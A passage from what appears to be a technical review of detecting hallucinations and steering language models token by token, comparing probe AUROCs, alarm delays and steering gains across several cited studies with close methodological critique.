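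The same scoring rule gives a detector no credit for an advance warning. If a probe run at the end of the prompt correctly flagged a risky answer, its warning would count as a false alarm.

Most of the speedup came from scoring individual tokens better. Replacing logistic regression with decision trees saved 12.9 tokens, adding CUSUM to the trees saved another 4.5, and switching to the recurrent network saved 1.9, which is within the noise. The learned score used only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the measured 11.5. The formula treats the scores of neighbouring tokens as independent when they are strongly correlated, but correlation alone doesn't explain the difference, because the standard correction for it predicts a delay of about 126 tokens. Itkin attributes the mismatch to both calculations assuming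 a long run of evidence, while the detector raises the alarm within about 11 tokens, before the correlation between scores has faded.

Rescaling the scores can't shorten the delay, because it changes the evidence and the threshold in the same proportion. Itkin also added a measurement of how far five resampled responses contradicted each sentence, which contained new information but didn't reduce the delay. Itkin names probes of the model's internal states as one possible source of better measurements.

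### First hallucinated tokens and later ones

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found that the first token of a hallucinated passage is much easier to detect than later ones. They used the RAGTruth responses of four open-weight models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B Instruct. For each token, they recovered the scores the model had given to the possible next tokens and used them to compute signals such as entropy and the probability of the chosen token. They then measured how well each signal separated the tokens at each position in a hallucinated passage from tokens outside any hallucination.

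For the first token, entropy and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the chosen token was) gave AUROCs of almost 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every signal was only slightly better than guessing. A likely reason is that several names may have similar probabilities before the model starts writing one, but once it has written the start of a wrong name, the rest is easy to predict.

This helps early detection. Most of the evidence comes at the start, so a detector based on entropy gains little by waiting. An entropy-based alarm could also go off before the model generates the false token, as with first-token entropy in short answers.

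But an AUROC of 0.8 is low for an event this rare. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 13% of first tokens at a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. Snel and Oh also found that the signal's strength varied a lot between responses.

The comparison may also exaggerate the signal. Names and other new information tend to start with an uncertain token even when correct, while most of the faithful tokens in the comparison come from the middle of a word or phrase. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated tokens with faithful ones by position, but they counted the faithful tokens' positions from the start of the response. Comparing the first tokens of false names with the first tokens of correct names would show how much of the signal is specific to hallucination.

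### Streaming probes for invented names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained hidden-state probes to flag false entities, their term for names, dates, citations and similar items. They prompted five models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 70B, for long answers full of specific details.

To label the answers, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out the entities and check each one with web search. It labelled an entity as hallucinated if it judged the entity false or couldn't verify it. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered entities. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in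 the labels.

The simplest version is a linear probe near the top of the network. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights that make the hidden states easier to classify. These adapters can change what the model writes, so the researchers penalised such changes during training. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia answers |
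|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 |

The trivia test was easier because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five samples or wrongly in all five. On the long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities and wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

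These AUROCs don't measure when the alarm came, because each entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. A probe that gives a high score only to those digits gets full credit. Training encourages this, since in its later stages one high-scoring token is enough to mark an entity as hallucinated. The median entity has five tokens, so an alarm at its last token comes four tokens after its first. Nine in ten entities have at most 13 tokens, so if the probe catches one of these, the delay is at most 12 tokens.

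The evaluation also covers only tokens inside entities that the labelling procedure has already found. In real use, a detector has no entity labels and can raise false alarms on any token.

Semantic entropy is the only method in the table that uses no part of the entity. For long answers, the researchers cut the text off just before the entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much they varied in meaning. Its AUROC of 0.714 therefore measures how well it warns in advance. A linear probe that also uses the entity scores 0.867, but the two methods differ in more than timing, so the gap doesn't measure how well the model's hidden states predict a hallucination before the entity begins.

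Obeso and colleagues also tested using the alarm to stop the model. They asked short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, stopped the model as soon as any token's score exceeded 0.5, and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know". Without the alarm, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With it, the model attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell by 83%, from 549 to 95, but correct ones also fell by 55%, from 212 to 96. A delay of a few tokens did no harm in this test because the system discarded everything the model had written.

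### Errors in long reasoning

An error in a model's written reasoning can affect many later sentences, but the model may also correct it. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes two scores after every sentence. The step score estimates whether the sentence introduces an error. The prefix score estimates whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong, and it can fall again after a correction. Both scores use an average of the sentence's hidden states, weighted toward later tokens. Because the detector has to wait for the sentence to end, the model finishes writing the first faulty sentence before even the earliest possible alarm.

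The three models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their reasoning averaged 18 to 32 sentences. Over all sentences, the prefix score had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.88. At the last sentence, where it predicts whether the final answer is wrong, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.92 for a distilled DeepSeek model.

The step scores for Llama 3.1 8B again show that AUROC can mislead about timing. From the first third of the reasoning to the last, the AUROC fell from about 0.89 to 0.82, but the share of faulty sentences that the detector caught at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rose from about a third to over 80%. Lu and colleagues attribute the early misses to early errors being rarer and leaving weaker evidence. A lower threshold for early sentences might catch more of these errors but also raise more false alarms. The early misses matter because more of the reasoning can build on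 those errors.

Detection lag is the number of sentences from the first faulty one until the prefix score exceeds 0.5. Average lags are reported only on a normalised scale from 0 to 100, but two worked cases give actual values. In the first, the model was asked when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. At step 15 its reasoning about Descartes' birthplace started to become confused, and the score rose from 0.22 to 0.46. The score reached 0.77 at the next step, so the alarm came one sentence late. The model returned to the question at step 22 and gave the correct dates, but the score was still 0.71 at the end. A system that stopped at the alarm, or rejected the answer because of the final score, would have lost a correct answer.

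The other case is a puzzle about the finishing order of five golfers. The score rose from 0.24 to 0.52 at step 12, then fell back and stayed below 0.5 until step 24, the first step labeled as an error. Lu and colleagues describe the rise at step 12 as an early warning, but they also point out that the model wrongly declared two compatible statements inconsistent at that step. The detector may therefore have flagged a real but unlabeled error on time.

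The labels in this case are doubtful for another reason. The paper counts the model's final answer, that Mya finished second-to-last, as wrong, although the puzzle as printed includes that statement among its premises. The model did contradict itself repeatedly before reaching that answer. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the verdict on the final answer when it assigned the labels, and the researchers discarded any reasoning whose last label disagreed with that verdict. A mistake in the answer key can therefore affect the labels for earlier sentences, and with them the measured lag.

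### What a given delay costs

How much a delay matters depends on how much of the text affected by the error is still unwritten. Suppose a model writes a 600-token derivation in which tokens 101 to 120 form one sentence, and tokens 108 to 110 are a wrong name that later steps rely on. The table shows how many tokens the model has yet to write when the alarm goes off.

| Delay | Left of the three-token name | Left of the sentence | Left of the derivation |
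|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1 | 11 | 491 |
| 3 tokens | 0 | 9 | 489 |
| 10 tokens | 0 | 2 | 482 |

A warning delayed by even one token may come too late to change the name, because the name's first token may have been the commitment step. After a delay of three tokens the name is complete, and after ten the sentence nearly is. A delay of one token or ten makes little difference to the derivation, because either way the model still has at least 98% of the text after the name left to write.

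An alarm can therefore be late for the current entity but early for the rest of the text. Itkin's fastest detector has a delay of 11.5 tokens, which would be too late for most of the entities that Obeso and colleagues labelled, since half of them have five tokens or fewer. In a derivation like this one, an alarm with the same delay would still come before almost all the later steps. A lag of one sentence, as in the Descartes case, is 3% to 5% of the average length of the reasoning that Lu and colleagues studied.

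The benefit of an early alarm also depends on how much the later text relies on the earlier text. In a list of unrelated facts, a wrong date in one entry needn't affect the next, so a late alarm can do little except mark the entry as doubtful. In a derivation, every later step that uses a wrong name may also be wrong. A warning could prevent those errors, but the model will probably keep using the name unless something removes or corrects it. The number of unwritten tokens is therefore only an upper limit on how much of the text an intervention can still change.

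## Readings and steering effects compared token by token

The number of unwritten tokens shows how much text an intervention could still change. Measuring the actual effect requires making the same intervention at successive tokens. *REACT*, by Zhang and colleagues, does this over the first few tokens of a model's written reasoning and compares the effect with how well a probe reads the same states. The paper measures whether the model's output is safe, not whether it is true, so applying its results to hallucination is an inference.

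The difference matters because safe outputs are very similar. In the paper's examples, the steered model declines with some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". That refusal suits nearly every harmful request, but a correct answer about the capital of Myanmar needs one particular name. The closest equivalent for hallucination would be steering a model to say "I don't know".

### One edit, then free generation

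The most detailed tests use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open-weight reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. The model receives a harmful request and begins reasoning. At one chosen token, the researchers add a vector to the hidden state in layer 20. The model then writes the rest of its reasoning and its answer without further intervention.

A second model, Llama Guard, judges the reasoning and the answer separately, and an output counts as safe only if both pass. On the main test set, 273 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, about 29% of outputs are safe without an edit. The position tests on this model repeat every setting with three random seeds.

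Zhang and colleagues build the vector from 170 pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same requests. They start with the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, then adjust it on 32 of the pairs so that adding it makes the safe continuations more probable and the unsafe ones less probable.

### Why the vector has to stay the same

To compare positions, the researchers learned a new vector at each one. The edit raised the share of safe outputs by 50 percentage points at position 3 but did not raise it at position 4. This difference might arise because the state at position 4 has lost its influence on the outcome, or because the training there produced a bad vector.

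Swapping the vectors between positions, with all edits scaled to the same length, showed that steering failed at position 4 because of the vector learned there. The vector learned at position 3 still gained 45 points when applied at position 4, while the one learned at position 4 failed at both positions. In a test on stored responses, the position-4 vector made both safe and unsafe continuations less probable, so it disturbed the model without favouring safety. Three new training runs at position 4 produced vectors with gains of 29, 6 and 0 points, while three at position 3 all gained 49 or 50, so training is evidently less reliable at position 4 in this model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, vectors learned at the two positions worked about equally well.

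The researchers therefore took the vector from position 3, kept its length fixed, and moved it from position 1 to position 9. The table compares these gains with the gains from retrained vectors and with the AUROC of probes that predict whether the output will be unsafe.

| Label in the paper | Position | Usual token just read | Probe AUROC | Gain, vector retrained | Gain, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
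| prompt | 0 | – | 0.648 | – | – |
| t0 | 1 | "Okay" | – | +6.4 | +7.8 |
| t1 | 2 | comma | – | +40.9 | +55.2 |
| t2 | 3 | "so" | 0.714 | +49.7 | +49.5 |
| t3 | 4 | "I" | – | 0.0 | +45.4 |
| t4 | 5 | "'m" | 0.750 | −1.8 | +27.5 |
| t5 | 6 | – | – | – | +39.0 |
| t6 | 7 | – | – | – | +8.3 |
| t7 | 8 | – | – | – | +10.9 |
| t8 | 9 | – | – | – | +12.2 |

With retrained vectors only, an experimenter would have dated the loss of control three tokens too early.

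### How far the two curves diverge

Between positions 3 and 5, the AUROC rises while the gain from steering with the fixed vector falls by almost half. By position 7, most of that gain is gone. This fits the timing argument's prediction that steering becomes less effective as detection improves.

The fall in leverage is much better established than the rise in readings. Zhang and colleagues measured the AUROC at only three points, too few to tell whether readings kept improving while leverage fell. With 272 examples, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so the rise from 0.714 to 0.750 is too small to rely on. On a second set of 450 harmful requests, derived from SORRY-Bench, the AUROC barely moved, at 0.659, 0.676 and 0.675. Leverage still fell on that set, from 29 points at position 2 to between 7 and 11 at positions 7 to 9.

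The researchers also trained probes on a separate collection of stored responses and averaged the AUROC over layers. It was 0.801 at the last token of the request, 0.859 at the marker that opens the reasoning, and 0.886 at position 3. About two thirds of this improvement came before the model had processed any reasoning. The AUROC reached 0.912 at position 4 but fell to 0.862 at position 8, so on this collection both probe accuracy and the steering effect eventually declined.

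The fixed vector was learned at position 3 and may suit the neighbouring states best. Its gain is smallest at position 1, the earliest of the nine, so lateness can't explain that result. A vector trained for the end of the prompt raised safe outputs from 29% to 78% in a single run, though another trained there from a different starting point reached only 59%. The gains in the table are therefore best read as lower limits on what an edit at each position could achieve. The researchers tried no other vector at positions 7 to 9, and they accept that those states might respond to a different kind of edit.

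A system can also read at one position and edit at another. In one run, Zhang and colleagues let the model write to position 5, applied a probe there, and went back and edited at position 3 if the probe signalled a risk. This produced 74% safe outputs, compared with 77% when a simpler gate and the edit were both at position 3. Going back preserved most of the control, but reading later brought no benefit.

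### One changed word carries the effect

By position 3, the model has usually written "Okay, so", and its next token is usually "I". The edit changed that token in 256 of the 272 pairs of runs checked, always from "I" to "the".

The gain could come from that changed token or from later tokens attending to the altered hidden state, a possibility that *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out for steering in general. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing four versions of each run.

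| Version | Hidden state at position 3 | Next token | Gain, StrongREJECT | Gain, SORRY set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | original | model's own | – | – |
| Full edit | edited | model's own | +50.7 | +27.3 |
| Token only | original | copied from the edited run | +49.6 | +26.8 |
| State only | edited | copied from the unedited run | −0.2 | +0.7 |

Changing only the next token, without editing any hidden state, reproduced about 98% of the gain. Restoring the original token after editing the hidden state eliminated the gain, even though the edited state was still available to every later token.

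Two other results in the paper fit this. When the researchers held the later text fixed, a small version of the edit shifted the next token's probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.093. The shift was 0.001 one token later and 0.0002 the token after that. The edit also worked about as well in layer 32 (79% safe outputs) as in layer 20 (77%). Layer 32 is the model's last, so an edit to its output can affect only the choice of the next token.

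In this case, the model's commitment comes largely from the text it has already written, and editing the hidden state is an indirect way of choosing a word. If the same holds for hallucination, a model that has written "Yangon" stays committed to that answer mainly because the word is already in the text.

The four-version test covers only one position and one layer in one model. It doesn't cover the late positions, so it can't show directly why steering has less effect there. Refusal may also be a special case, because earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found that safety training acts mainly on the first few output tokens. When a model answers a factual question, whether it starts with "I" or "the" has no obvious bearing on which city it will name.

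### What happens after a different opening

The model opens nearly every response the same way, so the same words usually appear at the same early token positions. To separate the effects of position and wording, the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with a neutral phrase and then applied the fixed vector at successive tokens after it.

| Opening | Safe without edit | Safe with edit at the best position | Best position | Share of unsafe outputs removed |
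|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 28% | 83% | 2 | 77% |
| "First," | 64% | 76% | 6 | 34% |
| "Initially," | 65% | 80% | 6 | 43% |
| "First, let me think." | 78% | 86% | 10 | 35% |

The word "First" and a comma raised the share of safe answers by 36 percentage points before any edit, more than any later edit added. This again suggests that the text carries the effect.

The edit worked best at the fourth token generated after each forced phrase. For the longest phrase, that was position 10, where the edit removed 35% of the remaining unsafe outputs. After the model's own opening, the same vector removed only about 12% to 17% at positions 7 to 9. An edit ten tokens into a response can therefore still change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the edit's effect depends on the opening move of the reasoning rather than on a fixed count of tokens.

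The exact location of the peak is less certain, because after "First," the gain was 12.2 points at the fourth new token and 12.0 at the fifth. With the model's own opening, the gain peaked at the second token, so the peak did not simply shift by the length of the phrase.

The large gains also come from a single family of models, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In Qwen3-8B, which isn't one of them, separately trained vectors raised the share of safe outputs by 5.9 points at position 1 and lowered it by 4.8 points at position 5. Each position was run only once, and the share of safe outputs without any edit varied between 77% and 82% across those runs, so the differences are hardly larger than the noise.

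### Recovery from wrong reasoning

The nearest evidence on correctness comes from experiments that cut wrong reasoning short and let the model continue. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided wrong solutions to math problems into five segments and sampled several continuations from points in each. A point counted as recoverable if at least one continuation reached the right answer. The share of recoverable points fell from 62.9% in the first segment to 24.9% in the last.

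This criterion is generous. If the researchers sampled ten continuations, as they did elsewhere in the paper, a recovery rate of 62.9% could mean that each continuation succeeded only 9% of the time. The body of the paper also describes plain resampling, while the figure caption says the model was being steered. If the model was only resampled, the result measures how firmly the preceding text fixes the answer, not the effect of steering.

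Other experiments without steering found a similar decline:

- *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the attempts it shows, success was high from the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low.
- *Re²* (2026) kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of wrong responses. For most of them, continuing from the first 20% was already markedly less accurate than starting again, and the loss grew with the length kept.
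- *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) sorted responses by whether the first reasoning step pointed to the right answer. Final accuracy was 40% lower on average when it didn't. The drop was 43% on difficult questions and 33% on easier ones, so difficulty alone doesn't account for it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model becoming "entrenched" in its error as the text grows. A simpler explanation would produce much the same curve. Suppose each wrong solution contains one fatal mistake at a random point, and the model can always succeed from before it and never from after it. Later cuts more often include the mistake, so the average recovery rate falls steadily, even though no single error becomes harder to escape over time. The sharp drops within single attempts at AIME problems fit this explanation well. An experiment to distinguish the two would need to align the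 solutions at the first mistake and measure recovery one, ten and a hundred tokens later.

The two accounts differ on how much an alarm's delay matters. If errors gradually become harder to correct, each token of delay makes repair less likely. If a single mistake determines the answer, the length of the delay after it makes little difference, as long as the system leaves the mistaken text in place.

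### Steering while the answer is still open

In the same data, recovery depended strongly on the model's certainty about the next token. When Wang and colleagues sorted the points by the entropy of the next-token distribution, recovery never exceeded 12.3% where entropy was low but reached 58.3% where it was high. A late point with high entropy may therefore offer a better chance of recovery than an early point with low entropy.

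Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, chose four multiple-choice questions on which Llama 3.2 3B gave its most common answer only 40% to 60% of the time. At every token of a response, they resampled the rest many times to estimate the probability of each final answer. They then steered the model towards a chosen answer by adding a vector at that token and every later one, and measured how much more often the model gave that answer.

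One question asks for the profit or loss on a book that costs 25.00 and sells for 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and ended with a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", the 114th token, and hardly at all afterwards. The edit continued to the end of the response, so the failure can't be explained by too short an edit. The result resembles the four-version test in *REACT*, where one written word also determined the outcome.

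Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated with the probability that the model would reach the correct answer without steering (R = 0.57, on logarithmic scales), and the average correlation over the four questions was 0.64. Zur and colleagues take this to mean that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain. More precisely, steering worked better where the target answer was still fairly probable, which isn't the same as uncertainty when several other answers are possible. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from only four questions, with ten steered continuations per token.

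The vector came from a late token, where it separated the two groups of responses with about 80% accuracy, probably because the answer was already in the text. Applying it at much earlier tokens still steered the model. A direction that is easy to find at late tokens can therefore be useful at early ones, as long as the experimenter has already learned it from other responses.

Uncertainty about the next word is a less dependable guide to where steering works. In the unedited *REACT* runs, the model followed the opening comma with "so" 99.8% of the time, yet position 2 had the largest gain. After the first word it wrote a comma every time, and the same vector had little effect there. The effect seems to depend on whether the final outcome is still open, which can be read from the next-token distribution only some of the time.

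Wang and colleagues built DynaSteer, a system that steers only early sentences with high entropy. It deletes the uncertain sentence and has the model rewrite it with steering applied, so the model never has to continue from a mistake in that sentence. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 69.2% to 74.8% and generated 107 extra tokens. Without the restriction to early sentences, accuracy was 74.0% and the extra text rose to 252 tokens. Without the entropy rule, accuracy was 75.2% and the extra text was 233 tokens. Steering late or confident sentences therefore more than doubled the extra text but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

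Short answers leave even less time to intervene. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards reasoning step by step on school arithmetic, and found that steering worked better when applied earlier. Without steering, some responses ended after about three tokens, before a later intervention could affect them.

### Reading correctness and steering towards it

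In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested both reading and steering, with correctness as the outcome. They sampled 32 solutions to each question from four models and compared right and wrong solutions to the same question at the same stage. Ordinary correctness probes averaged AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72 across questions, but only 0.51 to 0.55 between solutions to the same question. They then learned a separate direction for each stage of the reasoning and found that steering along these directions can change the outcome.

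If each stage has its own direction, comparisons of timing run into the same problem as at position 4. A weak effect at one stage could come from a poor direction rather than from the timing, and only testing the same direction across the stages would show whether the direction is the cause.

Steering can also fail because the direction was chosen for how well it reads. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions ranging from a probe's weights to the difference between group averages. In all three models, the directions that read truthfulness best had AUROCs of about 0.96 but steered it weakly, and the ones that steered it best read it somewhat worse. Steering along the weights of the most accurate probe could therefore fail at any token.

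Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched for a usable steering direction more thoroughly than is practical in a large model. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a number puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and may back out of dead ends. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. The researchers then steered at many positions and in many parts of the network, using vectors from probes, from differences between averages, and from direct optimisation towards correct answers. None of these vectors consistently improved the results.

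Steering too late can't explain that result, because the search included early positions. The model is tiny and the task narrow, but the puzzle resembles factual questions, and differs from refusal, because the right next move depends on the particular numbers. A single vector added to every problem may be unable to supply that move.

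## Steering before the first token

If steering fails because the warning comes too late, it should work when detection and steering both happen at position 0, before the answer begins.

### Seven models steered at the end of the prompt

Roy and colleagues tested this on two GPT-2 models, four Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The GPT-2 and Pythia models are older and trained only to continue text, while the Qwen model is instruction-tuned. They used 500 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles.

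The researchers trained probes at positions 0 to 4. They then steered at position 0, in the best probe's layer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations of that layer's hidden states. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength turned a wrong answer into a right one.

| Model | Accuracy | Probe AUROC, position 0 | Probe AUROC, position 4 | Best probe, positions 0–4 | Output confidence |
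|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

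Lateness can't explain this failure, because the edit came before the first answer token. Apart from the explanations that the researchers offer, a direction that doesn't cause the answer or an edit of the wrong size, there is the problem that came up with the number puzzle: a single vector has to serve every question. In the top layer, ignoring a final rescaling step, the scores for the next token become

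W(h + αv) + b = (W h + b) + αW v

The last term doesn't depend on the question, so the edit raises the scores of the same words every time. An edit in a lower layer could do better, but only if the layers above turn a general push towards "correct" into the name that answers each question.

The vector may still have come from a later position, since the researchers took it from the best probe and don't report that probe's position. A vector learned after the first token could partly describe the words already written. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zur and colleagues found that a vector learned at a late token could steer the model at earlier ones.

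### Whether the readings peak before the answer

In three of the larger models, the probe did better at position 0 than at position 4, the reverse of what the timing argument assumes. The AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.580 in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.012), from 0.630 to 0.601 in Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.038) and from 0.658 to 0.592 in GPT-2 XL (p = 0.054). None of these results survives the Holm correction for multiple tests, although Roy and colleagues state that the first one does. With seven tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/7, or 0.0071.

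Comparing positions 0 and 4 also leaves out the positions between them. In all seven models, the best probe over the five positions scored higher than the probes at positions 0 and 4. If the researchers used the same layers throughout, the best score must have come from position 1, 2 or 3, after the model had begun its answer. Some of the difference may come from choosing the best of five noisy scores. The study therefore doesn't establish that readings are best before the answer.

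Output confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, beat the best probe in all five models with at least 410M parameters. The paper's abstract gives the largest gap in AUROC as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but the figures in its table give 0.101. Subtracting the probe's AUROC at position 4 instead of its best AUROC gives exactly 0.157, which may be where the abstract's number came from.

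Confidence in this form can only be measured once the answer is finished, so Roy and colleagues see the probe's advantage as being able to flag a question before generation, which they say output-based methods can't do. But the first-token entropy that Gabriel and Wang tested is calculated from output probabilities and is available at position 0 whenever the answer starts immediately. The seven-model study doesn't compare its probes with first-token entropy.

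### Why exactly zero is surprising

Based on the reported accuracies, the seven models gave about 2,430 wrong answers in total. Steering each of these at six strengths produced about 14,600 answers, and none was correct. Even a useless edit should correct a few answers by accident, because a small disturbance can reverse the order of right and wrong tokens that have nearly equal scores.

The result is harder to believe under sampling. Roy and colleagues repeated the experiment at temperature 0.7 and again reported a correction rate of 0%. But sampling alone should sometimes produce a right answer where greedy decoding gave a wrong one. Suppose the chance is only 1% per attempt. Qwen2.5-7B had about 180 wrong answers, or 1,080 attempts over the six strengths, so the chance of no correct answer at all would be 0.99 to the power of 1,080, about 1 in 50,000. (This treats the attempts as independent.)

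The scoring may be partly responsible. If an edit made the model write "The answer is Paris" instead of "Paris", an exact match would fail. Strong edits may also have ruined the text. A software fault could also be the cause. The paper mentions two that the researchers had to avoid when extracting hidden states, and neither produces an error message. If an edit never reached the model, greedy decoding would repeat every wrong answer and give exactly zero corrections, but that wouldn't explain the zero under sampling.

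The paper doesn't report how often steering changed an answer or how often it made a right answer wrong, either of which would show whether the edits had any effect. Without these figures, the study is weak evidence that steering at position 0 can't work. The probes were also poor, and a direction that separates answers with an AUROC of about 0.65 may have little to do with truth.

### Perfect detection of invented places

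Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied a case where detection is much better. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The right response to all of these questions is to refuse, so one vector could in principle work for every one.

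A linear probe at the end of the prompt separated 50 invented entities from 50 real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 upwards. The probe detects whether the entity is real rather than whether the model will hallucinate, because questions about invented entities have the same label whether the model refused or answered them. The names themselves also partly reveal whether an entity is real, since the length of a name's input vector, before any layer has run, classified 83% of the entities correctly.

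The researchers built a detection direction in two ways. First, they took the difference between the average hidden states for invented and real entities. Second, they used the output matrix W, in which each token's row is the direction that raises that token's score. They averaged the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". They also built a refusal direction from W, subtracting the average row for words such as "The" and "Yes" from the average for words such as "No" and "cannot".

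The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12 for the word-based detection direction, an angle of about 83 degrees, and −0.06 for the detection direction based on averages.

A two-dimensional example shows how a direction can detect invented entities perfectly but give little control over refusal. Suppose the hidden state is (0, 0) for real entities and (4, 0) for invented ones. The first number separates them perfectly, so the detection direction is (1, 0). The model refuses if the component of its hidden state along the refusal direction, r = (0.12, 0.99), is greater than 1. The cosine between the two directions is 0.12.

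To combine them, Galeone and colleagues rotate the detection direction towards refusal by an angle θ:

d(θ) = cos θ · d₁ + sin θ · d₂

Here d₁ is the detection direction and d₂ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it, rescaled to length 1. In the example, a 15-degree rotation gives (0.97, 0.26). The table shows the component along r after different edits.

| Edit | Invented entity | Real entity | Outcome |
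|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.00 | Answers both |
| 2 units along detection | 0.72 | 0.24 | Answers both |
| 2 units along the rotated direction | 1.23 | 0.75 | Refuses only the invented one |
| 2 units along refusal | 2.48 | 2.00 | Refuses both |

The small rotation triples the push towards refusal, although the new direction still has a cosine of 0.97 with the old one. Each edit moves both entities by the same amount, so it can separate them only because the invented entity was already 0.48 closer to refusal. A push of 0.75 units directly along r would have the same effect on refusals as the rotated push.

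### What the rotation did in the model

Galeone and colleagues tested the rotated direction on 60 new invented questions by adding it in layers 20 to 25 during generation. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names. For more plausible questions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, they rose from 13% to 60% (from 4 to 18 of 30). The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

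These figures compare the rotated edit with no edit, so they don't show that the rotation helped. The researchers compared angles only on 20 easier invented questions. The model refused 12 of these without an edit, 17 with the unrotated detection direction, 18 with the 15-degree rotation and 16 with a 90-degree rotation. The two-dimensional example doesn't describe this behaviour well, because its push towards refusal is eight times as strong at 90 degrees as at 0.

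The detection direction also steers better than the paper's title suggests. On 100 invented questions, the word-based version cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real questions. This effect isn't surprising, because the word-based version includes words that often begin a refusal. The version based on averages, which uses no chosen words, had the opposite effect and reduced refusals.

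Much of the cosine of 0.12 may come from the choice of words. Both word lists promote "I" and oppose "The", while "It" is promoted in one list and opposed in the other. If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and take this consistency as evidence against an effect of word choice, but they used the same lists for every model, so the overlap could have affected all four results.

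A low cosine doesn't rule out steering either. The same model normally wraps JSON, a data format, in markers that set off code. Adding a direction built from two output tokens removed the markers every time, although that direction was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the average hidden states with and without markers. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between two directions can't predict whether a behaviour is steerable.

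### Readings that accompany the answer

Removing a component from a hidden state tests whether the model was using that component. When Galeone and colleagues removed the detection component from a late layer, the model's next token for the Norlandia question stayed the same, and its probability barely changed. The model could evidently choose its next word without the component the probe was reading.

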